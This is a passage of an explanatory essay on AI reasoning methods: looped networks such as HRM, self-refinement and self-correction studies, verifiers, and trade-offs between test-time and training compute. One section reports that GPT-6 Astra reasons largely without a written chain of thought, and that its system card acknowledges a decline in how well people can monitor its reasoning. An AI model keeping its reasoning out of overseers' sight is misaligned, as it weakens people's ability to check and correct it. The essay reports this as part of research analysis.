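The Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, about a thousandth of Inkling's total. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

HRM has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating a shared internal state. The network then produces a complete answer and a score that determines whether to stop. If it continues, the outer loop sends the provisional answer through the network again. This is close to self-refinement, except that the network never writes a criticism of its answer.

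*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* credited HRM's performance to its hierarchy of planner and worker. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. Before the ablations, HRM scored 32% on puzzles that aren't public and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, which used more compute, and that may explain part of the gap.

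The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

ARC Prize then varied the number of passes separately for training and testing. A model trained with up to 16 passes and tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model that had one pass in both. Additional passes during the test made less difference. Much of the benefit of refinement was therefore already in the weights after training, and the model could use it in a single pass. This weakens the argument that a system must revise its work *while it is doing a task*.

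HRM is also far from general. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers to the test questions. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% originally. It can't attempt a puzzle whose identifying code was absent from its training. It mostly learns each puzzle's rule by adjusting its weights, which is also a sort of iteration, but one that happens in the training procedure.

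The later Tiny Recursive Model keeps the repeated refinement but replaces the two modules with one small network of 7 million parameters. This simplification makes sense if the hierarchy contributes as little as ARC Prize found.

### Does GPT-6 Astra loop?

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* states that the model has a new architecture called recurrent depth, another name for looping, but cites no source. SBS News, a South Korean outlet, traces the story to a report in The Information based on anonymous sources, and says OpenAI has not clearly stated whether Astra uses such a design.

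OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report "confused". According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), he gave no details and didn't deny that the model used greater depth. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is too general to show whether the model uses a loop.

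Astra's behavior is better documented than its design. SBS News reports that Astra often wrote a much shorter chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or none at all. Without a chain of thought, Sol could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve problems that take almost 31 minutes. Reasoning that stays inside the network is harder for people to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as Infobae quotes it, acknowledges a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning from its chain of thought.

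A loop, more layers, or training that stored more intermediate results in the weights would each help explain the jump from 3.6 to 31 minutes. A loop and its unrolled copy give identical outputs, so testing Astra's answers alone could not establish which it has. Without writing out any working, Astra did mathematics that takes humans half an hour. Whatever the cause, this is the strongest evidence here that written reasoning is less necessary than it seemed when chains of thought first became popular.

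### What an inner loop can't replace

Looped networks would be a serious alternative to an agent's outer loop if that loop's only purpose were to provide more sequential steps. They can do some of the same reasoning without text and work on every part of the input at once. The claim that a general system must write down its thoughts and read them back is therefore too strong.

Still, rounds inside the network are far from being able to replace all the text that current systems write. To fit its 7.3 million stages into a single token, Inkling would have to run its 12 middle layers about 600,000 times. The research version's gains have been measured only up to ten rounds. Working on the whole input in parallel might reduce the number of rounds needed by a large factor for some problems, but not for those without a parallel shortcut. A long loop would also need somewhere to keep its intermediate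 results, since each round overwrites the last.

More rounds also can't supply information that the network doesn't have. Thinking Machines says that Inkling makes up for its limited knowledge by using search and other tools, and reports that it leads open models of similar size on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. To search, the model has to send a query, wait for the result and decide what to look for next. More rounds before each query can't replace that outer loop, or the one in any other task where the system has to act to find out what to do next.

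## Do models improve their answers by revising them?

The case for iteration requires that a system can find and fix its own errors. By 2022, researchers were testing this by having language models criticize and rewrite their own answers. Whether the new answer is better depends mostly on whether the model has a reliable way to tell that the old one was wrong.

### Draft, critique, rewrite, stop

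In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to have one language model write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The model repeated the last two steps until the feedback indicated that the draft was good enough, up to a maximum of four times. Each rewriting prompt included the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model could avoid repeating mistakes. In one example, the draft was a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow, and the rewrite used the formula N(N + 1)/2.

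The method needs no extra training. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, it improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied a lot between tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
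| Solving mathematics word problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because judges compared the two replies side by side. The two shares add up to 100%, so equally good replies would get 50% each. The refined reply won about three times out of four.

Revision hardly improved the model's math answers because the model rarely detected its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

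In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the model attempt a task, look at the result and write a short note about what went wrong, which their program added to the input for the next attempt. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran them. This raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set.

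The difference came from the quality of the tests. A program that passed all the model's tests was still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. Bad tests can pass a wrong program, which ends the loop too early, or fail a correct one, which may lead the model to make a harmful edit.

Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with tests and written reflections. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't identify programs that were already correct and kept editing them.

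### Taking away the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that several earlier successes had relied on software that checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revision loop as soon as the model got it right. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the correct answers.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of questions correctly. Revision with the answer key raised this to 97.5%, but without the key, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. Some wordings of the revision request lowered accuracy less than others, but none of those tested raised it.

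The answer key can raise scores without any reasoning. With it, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. If the model had instead guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out, two tries would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its score to about 88%.

Huang and colleagues also found that, in the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*, the requirements were clearer in the feedback prompt than in the first prompt, so part of the gain came from better instructions. With a fuller first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

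Revision can also be less effective than other uses of the same compute. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's GSM8K answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### The condition for improvement

A revision can do two things to accuracy: repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let c be the share of right answers that stay right after a revision, and r the share of wrong answers that become right. If accuracy after t revisions is $a_t$, then

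$$a_{t+1} = c\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t)$$

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced the two rates as measures of a model's ability to correct itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens over many rounds. If the rates stay the same, accuracy settles at

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r + 1 - c}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, then revises its answers once, keeping 95% of the right ones and correcting 20% of the wrong ones. It now has 57 + 8 = 65 right. A model that also starts at 60 but keeps 85% and corrects 15% drops to 51 + 6 = 57.

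| | c = 0.95, r = 0.20 | c = 0.85, r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 revision | 65% | 57% |
| After 2 revisions | 69% | 55% |
| After 5 revisions | 75% | 52% |
| In the long run | 80% | 50% |

The long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. If the first model had started at 90%, the same revisions would have lowered its accuracy to 80%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for a single revision to help a model whose accuracy is a:

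$$r > \frac{a}{1-a}\,(1-c)$$

The ratio of right to wrong answers, a/(1 − a), is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, revision lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one in 19 right answers, even if it corrects every wrong one.

In the sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 first got 191 right and only nine wrong. After revising, it had eight fewer right answers, so Reitich calculates that it spoiled between 8 and 17. It may have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 changed some right answers to wrong ones, but gives almost no evidence of how well it can correct mistakes.

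Yang and colleagues measured the two rates from one revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Their predictions closely matched the results for eight models on eight datasets. But their formula assumes that errors are as easy to repair in round five as in round one, which won't hold if a model repairs its easy errors first.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a DeepSeek model's. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% by the third round, while the DeepSeek model's stopped rising after the first, at 20%. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up a problem wrongly, which rechecking the arithmetic doesn't fix. If so, r falls as models improve, at least for revision without outside help.

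### Checking has to be easier than answering

A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong will also rewrite correct ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that most models correctly judged whether their own answers were right 60–80% of the time, but that the resulting corrections changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

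Starting accuracy explains how both can be true. If a model has 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones and judges 70% of each group correctly, it will flag 7 of the wrong answers for revision, along with 27 of the right ones.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's judgement of its own answers improves accuracy. The model answers each question 128 times and rates every answer, and the software discards those with low ratings. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. If the ratings are no better than chance, the gap is zero.

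How much a model's accuracy improves when it filters its own answers depends heavily on the task. To check a completed sudoku, you only need to look for repeated numbers, whereas solving one may take a long search. On 4 × 4 sudokus, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was right 8.8% of the time, but the answers it kept after checking them were right 25.8% of the time. Smaller Qwen2 models improved by close to zero, so a puzzle that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

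On trivia questions, every version had a gap of less than one point. A model that doesn't know when a battle took place has no better way to check the date than to produce it again, and neither does a person without a reference book.

Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers that passed the models' own checks and repeated the process. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, partly because the models converged on the same wrong answers to some questions. This procedure differs from rewriting a draft, but both reuse the model's own judgement without adding outside information.

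Song and colleagues did find one trend that favours larger models. With some methods of checking, the gap *relative to the room for improvement* grew steadily with training compute. Greater scale may therefore make self-checking more useful as well as reduce the number of errors to find.

### Training a model to revise

The models in the 2023 experiments revised their answers because they were prompted to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

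SCoRe, a training method that Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, has the model answer each question twice. It rewards a correct second answer, with a bonus if the first answer was wrong, and penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It therefore directly targets both r and c.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned to check its work without being rewarded directly for checking. Its training on mathematics and code rewarded correct final answers, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps in its chain of thought. It presumably learned to do this because rechecking led to more correct answers.

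*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) counts reinforcement learning among the methods that have improved self-correction in practice, which justifies the "yet" in Huang and colleagues' title. But these methods don't show that a model can learn to correct itself without outside feedback. During training, an answer key still provides that feedback and helps form the checking habit the model keeps afterwards.

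Models trained to reason also seem to benefit more from revising their work. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated puzzles into logic programs, and letting them revise the programs raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. All the models improved, but the stronger reasoning models gained the most.

### Blind spots that remain

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from users' errors. He put the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If a model corrects the mistake only when it comes from the user, the model has the knowledge to correct its own reply but fails to use that knowledge.

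The blind spot is how much less often a model corrects an error in its own reply than the same error in a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80 of the user's errors but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, compared with 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be out of date.

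Tsui traces the problem to training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction. The typical example in most ordinary instruction datasets contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors shrank the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank it by 89%.

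However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these figures measure only r. A prompt that made a model treat every answer as suspect would score well on this benchmark but might change many right answers to wrong ones elsewhere.

Tsui's results for naturally occurring errors are also much less encouraging. When he showed models mistakes they had made and missed, as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4–11% of them. Models may therefore not recognize most of the mistakes that matter in practice, wherever they appear.

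Telling a model whether its answer is right doesn't always help much either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested the effect of giving five models this feedback on their first answer to a multiple-choice question. Accuracy was higher than when the models reflected without feedback, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 at the low end and 7.4 points for GPT-4o at the high end. In further tests of up to five passes, revisions after the first added almost no information.

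The effect of revision also depends on the type of answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rarely overturned a wrong multiple-choice answer. Free-form answers improved quickly at first, but then drifted from the question and picked up new errors. In both cases, accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds of revision.

### An evaluator outside the model

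A loop can avoid most of these problems if something other than the model judges the result. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to search for better algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, ordinary code that runs and scores each candidate program. The language models propose changes, and the system stores the most promising programs as starting points for further changes.

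A bad proposal wastes some compute, but it can't displace a better program that the evaluator has already scored. This means c = 1 in the formula above, so accuracy rises towards 100% as long as r is above zero. Yang and colleagues saw this when they gave models a perfect checker.

A reliable evaluator can make even a poor reviser useful. If each attempt to repair a wrong answer has only a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one right answer, which the evaluator can then pick out. Without an evaluator, the system would have 300 mostly wrong answers and no way to tell which were right.

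A computer has to be able to run this kind of evaluator. Programs can measure how fast other programs are or check every line of a formal proof, but no such program exists for judging whether a business plan is sound or a diagnosis is correct. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that revision often works best with feedback that is more grounded than the model's own criticism. It warns that a critique may share the misconception behind the draft, in which case the revision just rephrases the error.

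Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee success, because the model still has to use it correctly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models exact feedback on their texts and found that some kept returning to versions that had already failed. Among the cases still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for how close the current text was to meeting the requirements.

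### A ceiling for coding agents

Software development is well suited to outside feedback because programs come with tests. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) of the software company OnCorps ask how far a coding agent can get by revising its work while its model stays the same.

Their central result is simple. Give each draft a quality score, and let B be the highest score that the agent can reach with its current model and harness. If the first draft scores $V_0$ and round t adds $\eta_t$, then

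$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

If the upper bound B is 0.9 and the first draft scores 0.4, all later rounds together can add at most 0.5, so the gain from each round must eventually shrink towards zero. A better harness could raise B without any change to the model, for instance if the agent writes a script that lets it test changes it couldn't test before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the model still limits what any harness can achieve.

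I don't think this is strong evidence against revision as a route to general intelligence. The theorem shows that a ceiling exists but not how high it is, and a ceiling at a perfect score would not limit an agent.

The accompanying experiment gives some idea of the gains in practice. An agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues, using either Anthropic's Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The average gain in the share of tests passed was:

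| Revision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.7 points | 15.6 points |
| Second | 3.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Third | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |

Revision made the program worse in at most 2.9% of rounds, which is far better than models did when revising mathematics answers without an answer key. But the harness stopped as soon as a program passed, so it kept models from revising correct work, as the answer key did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

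The shrinking gains don't prove that the agent was near a ceiling either, because solved issues add nothing to the later averages and the unsolved ones tend to be harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also found that programmers working before AI tools changed less and less code over a session, much as AI-assisted programmers do now. They propose testing one model with increasingly capable harnesses and running every round even after a success, but they haven't done this.

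The choice of model mattered more than anything else in the experiment. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the issues and Haiku 44–49%, counting an issue as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The researchers advise developers to focus on the first attempt rather than the revision loop.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of language models, applies the argument about compounding errors to the tokens of an answer. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still on course is

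$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, this gives the familiar 37% after 100 tokens, but only about 0.004% after 1,000.

Current models write much longer answers than this. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, writes about 152,000 tokens per task. If no error were recoverable, a model that wrote this much and succeeded half the time could make an error no more than once in about 220,000 tokens. Such a low error rate is possible, since many tokens are easy to predict and there are often several good ways to continue. But models may also succeed by recovering from errors, and reasoning models visibly abandon one approach and try another.

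LeCun's formula is a special case of the keep-and-repair formula, with r = 0 and every answer on course at the start. Suppose the model still has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, but also a 20% chance of noticing and repairing an earlier error. After 100 steps, it is on course about 95% of the time, compared with 37% without repair, and further steps don't lower the 95% figure.

This reply to LeCun depends on the model being reasonably good at repairing its errors. If the chance of repair is only 1% per step, the chance that the work is correct after 100 steps is 57%, and it eventually falls to 50%. Blind spots therefore matter most in long tasks, because the model can't repair errors it doesn't recognize, and these compound as LeCun describes. Agents do succeed less often as tasks get longer, though this could also be because long tasks contain harder steps.

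Some errors also can't be undone, however quickly the agent notices them. An agent can restore the previous version of a program it broke, but it can't take back confidential data it emailed to the wrong customer. It has to check actions like that before taking them, or be accurate enough not to need to.

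## What does test-time compute buy, and can training compute replace it?

A model that can't reliably repair its own mistakes can still use extra compute by starting again as often as the budget allows. More attempts and longer reasoning raise scores, often by a lot, but more training can raise them too. If training could replace all the work done at test time, a general system would need large amounts of compute only during training.

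### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tree search

Besides writing a longer chain of thought, a model can use test-time compute for repeated sampling, in which it answers the same question many times. The final answer is either the most common one or the one that scores best with a verifier, such as a set of tests or a second model that judges answers.

Tree search chooses between partial answers. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested a version called beam search on competition mathematics. With a budget of 16, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps, a verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This needs a verifier that can judge unfinished work. Snell and colleagues trained theirs by having the model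 complete each partial solution many times and recording how often it reached the right answer.

The choice between one long chain of reasoning and many short ones depends on whether tokens or time are scarce. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a mathematics benchmark. One long chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than a vote among several chains, but the vote could reach it 1.6 times faster because its chains ran at the same time.

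### A 1% chance, a hundred times

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer.

The formula applies to a single problem, and using a model's average success rate in it overestimates the result for a whole benchmark. Suppose a model solves half the problems 2% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 1%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it solves only about 43% of them, and it can never solve more than 50% however many attempts it gets.

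*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue on any given attempt, 17 attempts would have been enough to solve about 95% of them. After 250 attempts it had not solved 44%, so its chance on many of those must have been close to zero.

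The proportional gains from repeated attempts were largest for weak models. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. However, none of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any of the problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code. In principle, even these models would eventually produce a correct solution by chance, but that would take more attempts than anyone could feasibly run.

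### Picking out the right answer

All of these results count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is reasonable for programs that come with tests but not for most questions.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers without an answer key, either by a vote or with a network trained to score answers. With 100 times as many attempts, the largest gain in accuracy from either method was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

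A vote among sampled answers succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that the number of samples a vote needs grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the most common wrong one. With a perfect verifier, the number grows only as 1/Δ.

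Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 25% of the time, with its other answers scattered. A vote among 400 samples picks the right answer about 91% of the time. A perfect verifier does better with ten samples, because there is a 97% chance that at least one is right. If the two percentages were swapped, more votes would make the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

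### When more search makes things worse

A trained verifier makes mistakes, and the more candidates a search examines, the more likely the search is to find a bad one that the verifier overrates. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search beat independent attempts when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than they did. On the easier questions, accuracy fell as beam search used more compute. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only a step or two long. A more elaborate search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring each step, generally did worse than the simpler methods for the same compute.

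Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its answers. Its average accuracy kept improving well beyond the four rounds of revision it was trained on, but a revision turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones. They therefore chose among all the versions, by vote or with a verifier, instead of taking the last.

The best way to use a given compute budget depended on how hard the question was for the model. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy questions, while combining revisions with fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty gave the same accuracy as independent attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute. This saving is somewhat overstated, because Snell and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and didn't count the compute those attempts used. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no search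 method made much progress at any budget.

### Straight lines and exponential costs

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement included two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against test-time compute, and accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both.

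The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), pointed out that the compute axes were logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the compute instead of adding to it. A straight line on such a graph means that steady gains require exponentially rising compute. Suppose accuracy starts at 20% and every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points. Reaching 40% takes 10 times the original compute, 60% takes 100 times and 80% takes 1,000 times, so going from 60% to 80% requires 100 times as much additional compute as going from 20% to 40%.

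The results in *Large Language Monkeys* also look like a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. The o1 graph therefore couldn't show whether long reasoning was any better than brute force. Ord guessed that it was, but OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could check.

He had a similar objection to the results for o3, o1's successor. It scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI-1, where o1 had reached 32%. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 in its cheapest setting, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

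Ord is right about what the graphs mean, but o1's training graph also had a logarithmic axis, so his point isn't a reason to favour training over test-time compute. An exponential curve at one date also doesn't mean that a given score will stay expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls rapidly.

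Ord suggests that a steeper line or a higher ceiling would be better evidence of progress. His example is a 2024 comparison by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. People's scores on machine-learning research tasks rose more steeply with extra time than those of that year's language models.

More recent models still reach a point where writing more tokens stops raising their scores. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared many models' scores on four benchmarks with the number of tokens they wrote. As the token budget grew, the average score of the ten best models at each budget rose and then levelled off, whichever half-year the models came from. In most periods, the model that wrote the most tokens didn't have the highest score.

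This doesn't prove that longer reasoning made any one model worse, because the comparison is between different models and a weak model may produce long, unfocused reasoning. The budget at which scores peak has also generally grown over time. The data cover only single runs, so they don't show what repeated sampling could add.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

To find out whether test-time compute can replace training, Snell and colleagues compared a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. Each had the same total compute for pretraining (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and answering questions. The large model answered each question once, while the small model used its leftover compute for revisions or search.

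How much it had saved depends on how heavily people would use the model. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. If the large model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in pretraining, the small model can multiply its usual inference compute by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M = 14, they give the small model these budgets:

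| Tokens generated in use, relative to pretraining (R) | Small model's budget per question, relative to a single answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on harder ones if R was low. The large model did better on the hardest questions, and on more of the others as R rose. When a question was far too hard for the small model, even enough compute for hundreds of attempts rarely made up for its having had less training.

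The set-up favoured the small model in some ways. The large model used no test-time methods, and it had trained on the same amount of data as the small one, which may not be the best use of 14 times the compute. The result still matters historically because it showed that a model could beat a much larger one on some questions without using more total compute.

### What a tenfold saving in training costs

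In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) had already measured how training compute trades off against test-time compute in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. His players were versions of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead from the current position. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and varied how many positions the search examined before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, each 10-fold increase in training compute let a player perform equally well with about 15 times less test-time compute, until the search examined only one position.

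Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute could replace each other so easily, since a search uses far less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked at five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and chains of thought. They expected the rate to depend on the task:

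| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen trades as large as those in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The techniques also overlap, so combining several usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings.

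These estimates predate reasoning models, but Ruiloba Portilla got a similar figure from recent ones. According to his summary, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute. He did the analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international limit on training compute, to find out whether developers could get around such a limit by using more inference.

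Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply that it takes less test-time compute to replace training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and those with about 10 times more training needed 111,300. The models with less training therefore used about 14 times as many tokens, close to Jones's factor of 15 for Hex. Both of Ruiloba Portilla's figures count tokens instead of FLOPs, and a token from a larger model usually takes more arithmetic, so the true ratio in compute is probably lower still.

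His more robust finding is that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Some of this advantage could reflect other differences between the models, such as better training methods, and for many closed models the training compute is only an estimate. But he found the same pattern in two models OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one, which took about nine times more compute to train, scored higher on every benchmark at every level of reasoning effort.

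Extra reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between the larger and smaller models either. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. Similarly, in Snell and colleagues' experiment, extra training mattered most for the hardest questions.

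### When the saving pays

Whether such a trade saves compute overall depends on how many answers the model will give. Let T be the larger model's training compute and I the compute for all the answers it will ever give. A smaller model with a tenth of the training, which needs x times as much inference to match those answers, uses less compute in total if

$$\frac{T}{10} + xI < T + I, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{I}{T} < \frac{0.9}{x-1}$$

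If x is 25, the smaller model saves compute only if the larger model's lifetime inference would take less than about 4% as much compute as its training. If x is 14, the break-even point is about 7%. If each of the larger model's tokens also takes about three times as much arithmetic, x falls to roughly 4.5 and the break-even point rises to about 25%.

All three figures are low for a popular product. Villalobos and Atkinson say that a model's lifetime inference compute often greatly exceeds its training compute, because so many people use it. In that case, training the larger model uses less compute overall. The smaller model makes sense for a few valuable questions, such as an open problem in mathematics, or for testing what a future model will be able to do.

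The largest trades in their table save compute overall only if the model is used very little. If a developer cuts training compute by a factor of 1,000 and makes up for it with a million times more inference compute, the total falls only if the larger model's lifetime inference would have taken less than about a millionth of its training compute. By their rule of thumb, producing one token takes roughly the square root of a model's training compute. A larger model trained with 10^24 FLOPs would therefore have to produce fewer than about a million tokens, or 750,000 words, in its lifetime.

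This calculation assumes that a suitable larger model is available. Someone who already has the best model in the world can't switch to a better one, so to get better answers this week they have to use more inference compute, however much it takes to replace a given amount of training compute.

### Training a model for many attempts

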